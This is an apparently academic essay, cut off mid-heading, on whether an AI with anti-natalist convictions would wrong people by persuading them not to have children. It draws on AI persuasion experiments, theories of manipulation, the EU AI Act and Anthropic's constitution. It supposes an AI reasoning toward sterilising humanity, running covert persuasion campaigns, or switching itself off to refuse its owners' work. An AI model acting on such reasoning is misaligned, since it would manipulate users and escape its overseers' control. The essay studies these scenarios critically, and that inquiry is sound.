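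The exceptions concern the AI's own future. If it expects people to use it to settle the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds, it would become an accomplice in creating 10²³ or even 10³⁸ beings, by estimates D'Alessandro takes from Bostrom. If its rule is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, disabling the roughly 10¹⁰ people now alive would seem to be the better choice. Several philosophers defend a duty to violate some rights now when that is the only way to avoid violating more later. On the rival reading, the AI must reduce its future wrongs without committing any in the process. Even then, D'Alessandro thinks, it might classify painless sterilisation as permissible.

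Under rights-based ethics, it should not. A man who fears that an army will conscript him into a firing squad may desert, but he may not poison the town that pays the army's wages. The AI could likewise refuse the work or switch itself off. Its owners would then probably replace it with a more compliant system, but the replacement's actions would arguably not be the first AI's own.

An AI that cares about its rules would presumably prefer that other agents follow them too, and it can try to persuade those agents without breaking any of the rules itself.

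Another forum reader proposed a different rule, which is to respect the boundaries of sovereign agents, such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a country's border. This might block the anti-natalist conclusion at the start, since conceiving a child crosses no existing person's boundary. D'Alessandro replied that the idea resembles libertarian deontology, which bases morality on each person's ownership of herself, and that it would have to address the difference between non-interference and non-domination. A kind master who never gives his servant orders does not interfere with him, but still dominates him because the master could start giving orders at any time. A simpler problem is that an AI that reached anti-natalism by some other route could talk people out of having children without crossing any boundary.

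### Convincing the people in charge

D'Alessandro suggests that the AI might need to persuade only a fairly small group of leaders, if they could then persuade or coerce everyone else. Persuasion and coercion need separate treatment.

Suppose the AI convinces a head of government, and she orders doctors to sterilise the population. The citizens have not agreed, so this is an ordinary violation of rights on an enormous scale, and her own consent, however sincere, cannot replace theirs. If the AI approached her *because* she could force others, it chose coercion as its means and shares the blame, like someone who talks a friend into robbing a bank. A rule against the AI sterilising people would protect them little if it let the AI recruit a government to do so.

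If the leaders only persuade, consent remains possible, but the AI's honesty with them does not guarantee that everyone else can choose freely. A minister may repeat the argument fairly, and a factory owner who hears it may then let workers know that mothers will not be promoted. Whether each couple consents depends on their own circumstances when they decide.

Leaders who stick to persuasion could also face holdouts for centuries. Convincing a small group leads to extinction quickly only if the group is willing to use force, and then the extinction is not by consent.

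### The comparison with suicide

D'Alessandro admits that it may not be obvious whether voluntary extinction is a catastrophe. He thinks it would be one here, because people would have been persuaded by a highly motivated and perhaps superhumanly convincing agent rather than deciding through their own calm deliberation. He compares it to suicide. Many people who kill themselves act voluntarily in some sense, but under the influence of mental illness, cognitive impairment or social pressure, and we rightly call their deaths tragedies.

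The comparison fits some of the people an AI might persuade. For example, a woman who is deeply depressed after a stillbirth might ask an AI whether she should try again, and it might argue clearly that she should not. If she books a sterilisation the next morning, her consent is doubtful even if the argument was sound.

Suppose a healthy couple, both aged thirty and under no pressure, read the AI's case and the best replies to it, argue about it for two years and decide against children. None of the conditions that make those suicides tragic applies to them. Any objection would have to rest on the persuader's motivation or skill. Motivation cannot be enough, since people who campaigned against slavery were highly motivated too. Skill is more worrying, because if the AI could just as easily have talked them into having five children, their agreement reflects its ability more than the merits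 of the case, which would be a reason to doubt their consent even if nobody had lied to them.

Someone who kills herself loses her life, while a couple persuaded not to have children lose at most a family they might have enjoyed. If their choice is part of an act of self-harm, the self must be humanity, but on Feinberg's account a species has no interests that anyone could harm. So when the people persuaded are well and informed, the tragedy has to be the loss of humanity itself. D'Alessandro can accept this because he is asking whether the AI is safe. He argues that an AI can follow respectable moral rules and still be unsafe, and that safety should take priority when the stakes are catastrophic. His argument gives people a reason to prevent the campaign, but it doesn't show that the campaign would wrong anyone who listened.

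### An author and an adviser

Human anti-natalists campaign too, and hardly anyone thinks they wrong their readers. Häyry and Sukenick argue in an academic book that voluntary extinction should not trouble us too much, and they want to give activists a relatable reason to stay childless and to propose that others do the same. Someone who picks up the book knows what it is, can put it down, and can find plenty of people who disagree with it.

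The AI might instead be one that a billion people consult about their finances, health and marriages. A 39-year-old woman asks it about her chances with IVF. It gives her the correct figure, then adds that no child can consent to being born and brings up the unhappy childhood she mentioned in an earlier conversation. Everything it tells her is true, and it sincerely believes that she should not have a child.

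A fertility doctor who argued a patient out of having children would be behaving badly, because she came for help with her own aim and he used the appointment to pursue his. By taking her on, he agreed to act on her behalf, so he owes her a loyalty that an author does not owe a reader. He also has a narrower duty to stay neutral, meaning that he should not use the consultation to press a contested moral view she did not ask about. An AI that takes on the same role plausibly has the same duties.

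So someone who relies only on claims can object to honest persuasion in some cases, but the objection is limited. The woman can waive her claim to neutrality by asking what the AI thinks, and a system with a billion users will get that question many times. The objection also wouldn't cover an AI that published essays but never raised the subject with the people it advised, because it would be acting as an author.

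The number of users also matters because it affects whether anyone can get independent advice. A patient who distrusts her doctor can get a second opinion, but if everyone relies on the same AI, the second opinion comes from the same source as the first. Scanlon's test does not add up complaints, so a billion mildly annoyed people have no stronger case than one. But each user could object, for her own sake, to a principle that let one adviser press its moral views on everybody, because it would leave her with nobody independent to ask. Even if the AI kept quiet, she would depend on its restraint, which raises the worry about domination again.

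Häyry and Sukenick would deny that keeping quiet is neutral. They accept that having children gives people's lives meaning, but argue that it does so only because others manipulate people into thinking so before they can freely form their own goals. If they are right, a silent AI leaves an older and less honest influence in place. But an adviser's duty of neutrality covers her own behavior and does not require her to correct every other pressure on her client. A doctor can help a patient notice that her mother is nagging her for grandchildren without pushing the patient the other way. An AI that slipped praise of large families into its answers, on the orders of a government worried about pensions, would breach this duty as clearly as one that steered people away from having children.

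### Whether designers could make it keep quiet

D'Alessandro doubts that an overriding rule against promoting anti-natalism would be a simple fix. The AI's moral theory might make promoting anti-natalism the only satisfactory way to fulfil its duty not to harm, and it is unclear what the AI should do if another rule forbade that. Absolute rules are also hard to apply to risk, because almost any remark about nursery fees has some chance of putting somebody off having a baby. Banning every remark that carries this risk would leave the AI able to say very little, and any threshold of acceptable risk would be arbitrary.

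*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that training absolute constraints into AI systems has considerable safety advantages, including corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction by the people responsible for it. Constraints that do not entirely solve a problem can still be combined with many other safeguards. A narrow rule against unsolicited campaigning seems workable here, because such campaigning is much easier to recognise than harm in general. The AI can also always comply by not campaigning, so it never has to choose between two violations.

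Designers could instead train the AI to defer to human authorities on everything. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, report that fine-tuning a model to defer in this way substantially reduces existential risk, but makes it easier for users to deliberately get the model to behave unsafely in other ways. An obedient AI might still run an anti-natalist campaign if a customer asked for one, though it would not start one on its own.

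Forbidding the AI to argue against having children may also harm the AI. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Safety and Alignment*, objects to making AI persons safe and aligned, arguing that we have a duty to create persons with adequate self-respect. If the AI were a person, a lifelong ban on voicing its deepest moral conviction would be hard to defend. Requiring discretion only at work would be less of an imposition, since a doctor who keeps her views on procreation out of the consulting room can still write to the newspaper about them.

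A third forum reader suggested addressing the AI's reasons for wanting humanity to end. On views that give harm so much weight, humanity's survival may be a greater danger than its extinction, because the future could contain terrible suffering. By reducing that risk, people give an AI with such views less reason to want them gone.

### Taking humanity's side

Even if the AI were a better moral judge than any human being, people would have trouble knowing it. D'Alessandro points out that our confidence in an AI's morality cannot exceed our confidence in four things together: that we chose the right rules, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them correctly, and that it approximates them well when it cannot apply them directly. If each were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four held would be about 66 per cent (0.9⁴), which is low for a decision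 that nobody can reverse.

Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, denies that even a wiser judge would settle the matter. He imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who know our history well and conclude that they must remove us for this part of the universe to improve. Some people might collaborate on principle, and Williams would ask them, "Which side are you on?" Others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity", and Williams thinks they would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already have. We show this loyalty when we send help to human beings trapped in a burning building without first asking what they are like. It does not imply that humans matter to the universe. Williams thinks that nothing matters to the universe, but that human beings matter to us.

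Critics have compared this loyalty to racism. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who considers species membership as arbitrary as race. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and thinks we would hardly mind. Grau agrees, but says this is because we would still count our silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense, which never depended on genes. That seems a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but loyalty can still do harm. Williams acknowledges the lies and violence that often go with appeals to group identity.

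He also attacks the impartial standpoint from which someone might judge that humanity should end. Anyone who felt all the suffering in the world at once, he argues, would want to annihilate the planet. Savulescu and Peter Singer reply that this holds only if the observer ignores happiness. Grau answers that the world's pleasures would hardly console a being in such torment, and that we should not give much authority to a judge who could barely stay sane. But an AI might weigh suffering without feeling any of it, so Grau's point gives us less reason to distrust an AI than a tormented observer.

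The AI only talks to people, whereas the aliens come to remove them, so there is less to resist in the AI's case. Loyalty gives a listener a reason to go on wanting children even when she cannot refute the argument against having them, much as a man may stay with his family even when he cannot answer a clever argument for leaving. But loyalty gives her no claim against the AI for making the argument, or against neighbours who were convinced by it. It might justify her voting to switch the AI off, unless the AI has rights or her neighbours have a claim to go on listening.

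## Chatbots in persuasion experiments, and where persuasion becomes manipulation

The AI in D'Alessandro's argument is imaginary, but real chatbots have changed people's minds in experiments, mostly about politics. Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how easily they do this.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading chatbots with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, which showed how much ratings moved without persuasion.

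| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, picked the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them later came back, spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

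The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's views more, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People who had heard many falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

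In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on political views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a second donation.

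Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use, with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. The secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

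The two studies are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to sit through an argument, which few would do in their own time. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finding no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it.

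### From opinions to children

The decisions in both studies were far smaller than having a child. People only had to give their view of a policy or part with up to a pound. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but such effects can be uncorrelated with effects on attitudes, so even in politics, what changes people's opinions may not change what they do. Having a child also depends on a partner, a home and fertility, which an argument can't supply or remove.

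If a chatbot persuaded people not to have children, the fading of its effect would protect some of them more than others. A woman on the pill has to keep deciding not to have a child, and months later the chatbot's argument may have little influence on her. A man who books a vasectomy within a week of the conversation acts while the effect is strongest, and he will still be sterile after it fades.

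An AI could also come back to the subject for years. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to an earlier model remained after a month. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40 per cent of the total remained by the next, the effect would level off at about 17 points after each conversation (10 ÷ 0.6). It would level off lower if people got bored or more resistant. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, and eight weeks is too short to settle it for a decision people make over two decades.

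A direct test would randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot that argued against having children, then count their children twenty years later. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to allow this, so nobody knows how many people a campaign using such chatbots would convince. Whether the campaign would wrong them is a separate question, because an attempt at manipulation can wrong its target even if it fails.

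### What makes influence manipulative

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids this by deceiving them. This is a good first approximation, but manipulation may not involve deception, as when a grandmother makes her daughter feel guilty about wanting another baby. Robert Noggle reviews attempts at a better definition in his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He begins with ten everyday tactics, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgment, and none of the definitions fits all ten well.

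One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Taken strictly, this misses most everyday manipulation, since the target of a guilt trip usually thinks about it a good deal. If any non-rational influence counts, the idea covers far too much, including frightening pictures of what smoking does and smart clothes at a job interview.

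Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treated manipulation as a kind of trickery that includes more than lying. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Iago makes Othello fall short in all these ways. A difficult case for this account is a teenager who nags his father for a new phone until the father gives in because he is tired of hearing about it, even though he believes nothing false and feels nothing inappropriate.

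Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Iago, however, manipulates Othello without pressure, by dropping a handkerchief where it will mislead him. Most philosophers who write about this idea of manipulation claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

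Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers misdirection and much of what worries people about websites and apps. But teenagers can manipulate a friend into smoking by mocking him, without hiding what they are doing or why. This example also counts against the view that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden.

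Michael Klenk looks at the influencer's attitude instead. On his account, manipulators use a method without caring whether it reveals good reasons for doing what they want. This account works well for software. A system that learns by trial and error which notifications keep people on an app may have no intentions, but perhaps neither it nor its designers took any care over whether the notifications give users a reason to stay. The account works less well for a barrister who cares only about winning and uses sound evidence only because the jury is sharp. He doesn't care whether his method reveals good reasons either, yet it seems odd to say that he manipulates jurors by showing them good evidence.

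Some philosophers combine two accounts and say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases but does not explain what the two have in common. Noggle now thinks both work by inducing mistakes, because trickery produces a faulty state of mind and pressure gets people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation can be defined. He thinks influences resemble the clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

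### One campaign in four versions

Suppose Ruth is 34 and unsure whether to have children, and an AI is trying to persuade her not to. Everything it tells her about parenthood is true, but it could use any of four approaches.

- Open arguments: it tells her what it is trying to do, gives her the same arguments it gives everyone, and answers her objections.
- Fitted arguments: it knows that she fears poverty and loves her job, so it talks about nursery fees and stalled careers. It never mentions that her parents live nearby and have offered to look after a baby.
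- Friendship first: it spends six months as her confidante before it raises the subject.
- Covert agenda: she asks for neutral help with her household budget. The company that runs the AI has told it to discourage births, and it works the case against children into its advice.

The table shows whether each version counts as manipulation on each account.

| Account | Open arguments | Fitted arguments | Friendship first | Covert agenda |
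|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Only on the loose reading | No |
| Trickery | No, if the AI is sincere | Yes, if her picture ends up lopsided | Yes, if the friendship is a pretence | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes, if she fears losing the friend | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if she can't tell what it left out | Yes, if she can't tell what it is for | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Depends why it is honest | Yes, if it chose them only for effect | Yes, if it relies on affection | Not necessarily |

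The open version does best, though defenders of the trickery account disagree on a point that affects it. Some say the manipulator must regard the belief being encouraged as faulty, and others say the belief must actually be faulty. On the first reading, an AI that sincerely believes it is wrong to have children manipulates nobody. On the second, it may manipulate Ruth if anti-natalism is false, and anyone who campaigns in good faith for a mistaken cause may be manipulating people too. The first reading seems better, because a campaigner's honesty should not depend on whether she is right.

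The evidence is mixed on whether the campaign would persuade fewer people if it disclosed its aim. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories, found no detectable loss of effect when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. The effect did weaken when the AI was forbidden to use evidence and reasoned counterargument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion on British policy questions. In one version of that experiment, people read the chatbot's instructions word for word before they started. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that warnings help people resist. Perhaps a warning matters less when the facts clearly favour one side, as they do with most conspiracy theories.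 If so, it would protect people more in an argument about having children, which facts alone can't settle.

Ruth might also resist the AI less than she would resist a neighbour who made the same arguments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. The AI in the open version would benefit from this without doing anything to cause it.

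The accounts start to disagree when the AI fits its arguments to Ruth. Good advisers do this too, and a friend who knew that Ruth loved her job would naturally bring it up. The problem is that the AI doesn't mention her parents. If it would have mentioned them had they been ill and in need of care, it is choosing facts by whether they support its case, not by how much they matter to her. On the trickery account, this can be manipulation even though no statement is false, because it draws her attention away from something relevant. It is not manipulation on the pressure account, since she is free to think about her parents herself.

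Pressure matters most in friendship. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and they note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. Ruth may go along with the AI partly because she does not want to disappoint it, and her affection for it is no reason to stay childless. But people often influence their friends without manipulating them. The philosopher Sarah Buss also points out that courtship involves a good deal of manipulation, much of it benign or even valuable. Ruth's case seems wrong because the AI became her friend in order to change her mind about children, and she would probably feel differently about the past six months if she knew.

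The covert version looks the worst, but on three of the five accounts it may not count as manipulation. Ruth reasons carefully about true statements, so the AI doesn't bypass her reason in the strict sense, and nobody pressures her. The AI may even care that she sees the real reasons against having children, in which case it passes Klenk's test. Only the accounts based on trickery and hidden influence clearly explain what is wrong, which is that Ruth has a false belief about whose purposes her adviser serves. This is a reason not to use any of the other three accounts on its own.

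Covert persuasion by AI has already happened. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses a field experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated users on the discussion site Reddit, until an ethical backlash stopped the experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose a free e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, without being told that the catalogue contained sponsored titles. But if the results of Velez and colleagues carry over to family decisions, a covert campaign would convince far fewer people than an open one, provided that people would sit through the open one.

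### The persuader who could argue either side

Everyone in the four versions heard arguments against having children. A sufficiently skilled AI could presumably have argued just as well for a large family. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It moved average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

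Debunking conspiracy theories had some advantages over promoting them. It produced more large changes of mind, and later corrections reversed the effect of promoting the theories. Telling the AI to provide only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting them.

When a persuader is good at both sides, being convinced by it is poor evidence. Imagine that it convinces 90 per cent of people when its claim is true and 85 per cent when it is false. Ruth hears a claim that she thinks is as likely to be true as not, and finds herself convinced. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, someone like her would end up believing 90 of the true and 85 of the false. So the chance that a claim she believes is true is

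90 ÷ (90 + 85) ≈ 51 per cent.

Being convinced should therefore raise her confidence that a claim is true from 50 per cent to only about 51. She would learn more from staying unconvinced, because only 10 of the 25 claims (40 per cent) that failed to convince her would be true.

Ruth could object that she has the arguments as well as the feeling of being convinced. A mathematician who has checked every line of a proof doesn't need to worry that its author could also write a persuasive false one. But few people can check an argument about parenthood that thoroughly, especially when it is made in 300-word replies. The unconstrained AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants could hardly tell which were accurate.

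Making the persuader stick to the truth would help with factual claims. If it could then convince people of only 30 per cent of falsehoods, Ruth should be 75 per cent confident in a claim it convinces her of (90 ÷ 120). The restriction would help less with the decision itself, because a skilled advocate could argue for either choice using only true statements, such as that nursery fees are high or that most parents love their children.

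If an AI of this kind persuaded Ruth to stay childless, she may know everything a doctor would want her to know about childlessness and still not know that the same AI could have talked her into wanting children. Patients would expect a surgeon to mention that he earns a commission on the operation he recommends, because it affects how far they should trust his advice. The AI's ability to argue either side also affects how far Ruth should trust its advice, so a demanding standard of informed consent would require her to know about it.

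A person can still make an informed choice after hearing such an advocate. Jurors hear skilled barristers who could have argued the opposite case, but this does not make their verdicts uninformed, because they hear both sides and have time to deliberate. Ruth would need something similar, and asking the AI to argue against itself would not be enough unless she had reason to think it would try equally hard.

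Whether Ruth should have children depends largely on what she wants, and there may be no independent truth for her to discover. If the AI could give her either desire in an afternoon, more argument might only replace one desire with the other. Waiting would be a better test of what she wants. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded after several months, so a preference that lasted a year without further conversations would more plausibly be her own. At 34 she could probably wait that long, but at 41 she might no longer be able to have children by the end of the year.

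### When manipulation makes consent void

On a rights-based view, manipulation wrongs Ruth only if she has a claim against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes recognising a right not to be manipulated. Sophie Gibert argues that no such right is needed, because manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The covert adviser is an easy case for Gibert, since Ruth asked for neutral help and the AI agreed to give it. The AI that fits its arguments to Ruth is a harder case, because if it has promised her nothing and tells her no lies, it is not obvious which of her other rights it infringes.

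Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation is a distinctive way of using someone, in which the manipulator leaves the person's ability to act on reasons intact but makes it serve his own ends. On this view, Ruth can complain even if she ends up happier without children, because the AI used her own reasoning to impose an aim on her. This seems to explain why people resent discovering that someone manipulated them for their own good, which an account based on harm can't easily do.

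As in the kidney case, wrongful influence does not always invalidate consent. Suppose the AI flatters Ruth into reading a book on the ethics of procreation. She then reads the book's critics, and a year later she decides not to have children, for reasons she can defend. The flattery may have been a minor wrong, but it no longer explains her choice.

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent, though they disagree about which influences are manipulative. Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy, because the manipulated person still makes her own choice. That view seems too permissive when a trick she had no real chance to notice changed her choice. But a single manipulative remark in a long, otherwise honest conversation should not invalidate everything that follows. The most plausible test is whether the manipulation changed the person's choice and whether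 she had a fair chance to recover from it before she acted.

If Ruth's consent fails this test, it matters whether anyone acted on it. A surgeon who sterilises her needs her permission, and if the AI deceived her into giving it, he may not have it, even though he has behaved impeccably. But if she simply never has a child, nobody has acted on her permission, and her only complaint is against the manipulator.

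A campaign to manipulate a whole population out of having children would therefore wrong everyone it manipulated, including those it failed to convince. It would not follow that humanity's end was a further violation. But whoever ran the campaign could not defend it by saying that everyone had agreed, because they would have obtained that agreement by wronging people.

How strong each person's complaint is would also depend on when she found out about the hidden agenda. Costello and colleagues reversed false beliefs with a correction soon afterwards. If Ruth found out at 35, she could reconsider and still have the choice the AI tried to take from her, but at 55 she would only learn what had happened, too late to make that choice.

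### How a law and a company draw the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. It covers subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The prohibition applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people. A separate clause covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires harm.

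Much of a childlessness campaign might not meet the harm condition. If a covert adviser leads Ruth to stay childless and she is content, it is not clear that she has suffered significant harm. Harm to others also counts, but those others do not include children who are never conceived. A woman who was deceived into sterilisation and regretted it would have a much stronger case. So might couples in poverty, if the AI had targeted them because they were desperate about money.

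Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to train them. Its rule against manipulation applies even when no harm results. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

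These rules draw on several of the philosophical accounts. The warning about disclosure applies to the covert adviser, and to the friend if the AI would rather not say why it became one. The rule on selective emphasis applies to the AI that keeps quiet about Ruth's parents. The constitution also discourages some honest persuasion. By default, Claude should be reticent about its own opinions on contested moral and political questions and should encourage people to think for themselves, partly because it talks to so many of them. Claude should therefore not start even the open campaign unprompted, though it may write an anti-natalist essay for someone who asks.

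The law is narrower, but it lets regulators fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The constitution covers more kinds of influence, but it applies only to one company's models, works only as far as training succeeds, and gives Ruth no grounds to sue. Neither is aimed at a persuader who can argue either side. An AI that wrote accurate, openly one-sided essays for every customer who ordered one would probably break neither rule, even if each essay convinced nine readers out of ten.

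## Television dramas and payments used to lower birth rates

Long before chatbots existed, governments and broadcasters changed how many children people had, often without forcing anyone. *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change* (Hickey, Rieder and Earl, 2016) argues that states should deliberately encourage smaller families, though it does not advocate extinction. It cites an estimate that if women had half a child fewer on average, the world would emit 5.1 billion fewer tons of carbon a year by 2100, a reduction equal to about half of 2013 emissions. For the United States, it discusses lowering the total fertility rate (the average number of children per woman at current birth rates) from 1.9 to 1.4. A stable population needs a rate of about 2.1, so if a country stayed at 1.4, each generation would be about a third smaller than the one before (1.4 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 0.67).

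They place policies on a "coercion spectrum", according to how likely each type is to end in coercion:

- Choice enhancement: the state educates girls and makes contraception easy to get.
- Preference adjustment: posters, songs and dramas make small families look attractive.
- Incentives: the state pays people to have fewer children, or charges them for having more.
- Coercion: officials force people to undergo abortion or sterilisation.

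Hickey and colleagues think that states ought to enhance choice anyway, and that open coercion is almost always wrong. They defend going as far as preference adjustment and incentives because schools and clinics take decades to lower birth rates and have the most effect in poor countries, where people emit least. They argue that any right to decide how many children to have cannot be a right to decide free of all influence, which seems correct. Others can try to interest a woman in something else without violating her claim not to be stopped from having a child.

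### Soap operas, cable and a radio serial

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy to reduce births and for a time outlawed advertisements for contraceptives. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 per cent. Most Brazilians watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of a single network, Rede Globo. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea studied whether these programmes had contributed to the fall. They looked at 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999, and found that 72 per cent of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one.

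Globo's signal reached some parts of Brazil much earlier than others, covering 4 of 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. This let La Ferrara and colleagues compare births in each area before and after the signal arrived, while allowing for the general fall in births across the country. With the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.5 percentage points lower, or 5 per cent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling is associated with a similar difference. According to Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the signal could account for about 7 per cent of the fall in Brazilian fertility.

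Several pieces of evidence together make it unlikely that Globo just happened to reach first the places where families were already shrinking. Politicians handed out broadcasting licences largely as favours, and births in an area did not start to drop until the signal came. A rival network that relied on Mexican and American imports had no detectable effect. Viewers also seem to have paid attention to the characters. In 33 per cent of sampled areas with the signal, the twenty most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 per cent of areas without it. The effect on births was stronger among women close in age to the heroine. This evidence is still weaker than assigning the signal at random would have provided.

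*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) followed women in 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, during which 21 of the villages got cable television. The most popular programmes showed city families in which women often worked outside the home and had fewer children than rural viewers did. After cable arrived, women reported more independence and a weaker preference for sons, and births fell, mostly because women waited longer between them. The average village had had cable for only six or seven months when the interviewers returned, so it is hard to know whether these women ended up having fewer children or just had them later.

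Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results. But they found no effect on the status of women with no schooling, who made up just over half the sample, and warned that some of the findings might be due to chance because so few villages gained cable. In Brazil, the effect was strongest among the least educated, so the two studies conflict on who is easiest to influence.

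The Tanzanian radio serial *Twende na Wakati*, which ran from 1993 to 1997, was made to promote family planning, whereas Globo and the Indian cable channels were not trying to lower birth rates. Everett Rogers and his colleagues compared most of the serial's broadcast area with the Dodoma region, where the local transmitter did not carry it until 1995. The Communication Initiative reports that by then 53 per cent of people in the broadcast area had heard it at least once.

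The charity evaluator GiveWell (2012) reviewed the results. In the broadcast area, the share of married women who said they used family planning rose by 10 percentage points in two years. In Dodoma it fell by 11 points, then rose by 16 once the serial began there. But Rogers and his colleagues found no significant effect on how many women were pregnant or on the number of children people considered ideal, which fell by 0.3 in the broadcast area and 0.4 in Dodoma. GiveWell considers even the result on contraception weak evidence, because Dodoma was better off to begin with, other health programmes were on the air, and clinics were spreading quickly. In the broadcast area, the share of people with family planning services in their own village rose from 45 to 78 per cent in four years.

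In a field experiment in Burkina Faso, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (*Mass Media and Contraception Use*, 2026) gave radios to 1,600 women who had no access to mass media. Where stations ran a campaign about contraception, having a radio increased contraceptive use by 16 per cent. The campaign reduced births by 9 per cent, and women reported higher welfare. In places without the campaign, having a radio lowered contraceptive use by 14 per cent and reinforced traditional ideas about men and women. The researchers attribute the campaign's success to fewer women believing misinformation, not to any change in what they wanted.

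### Whether the viewers were manipulated

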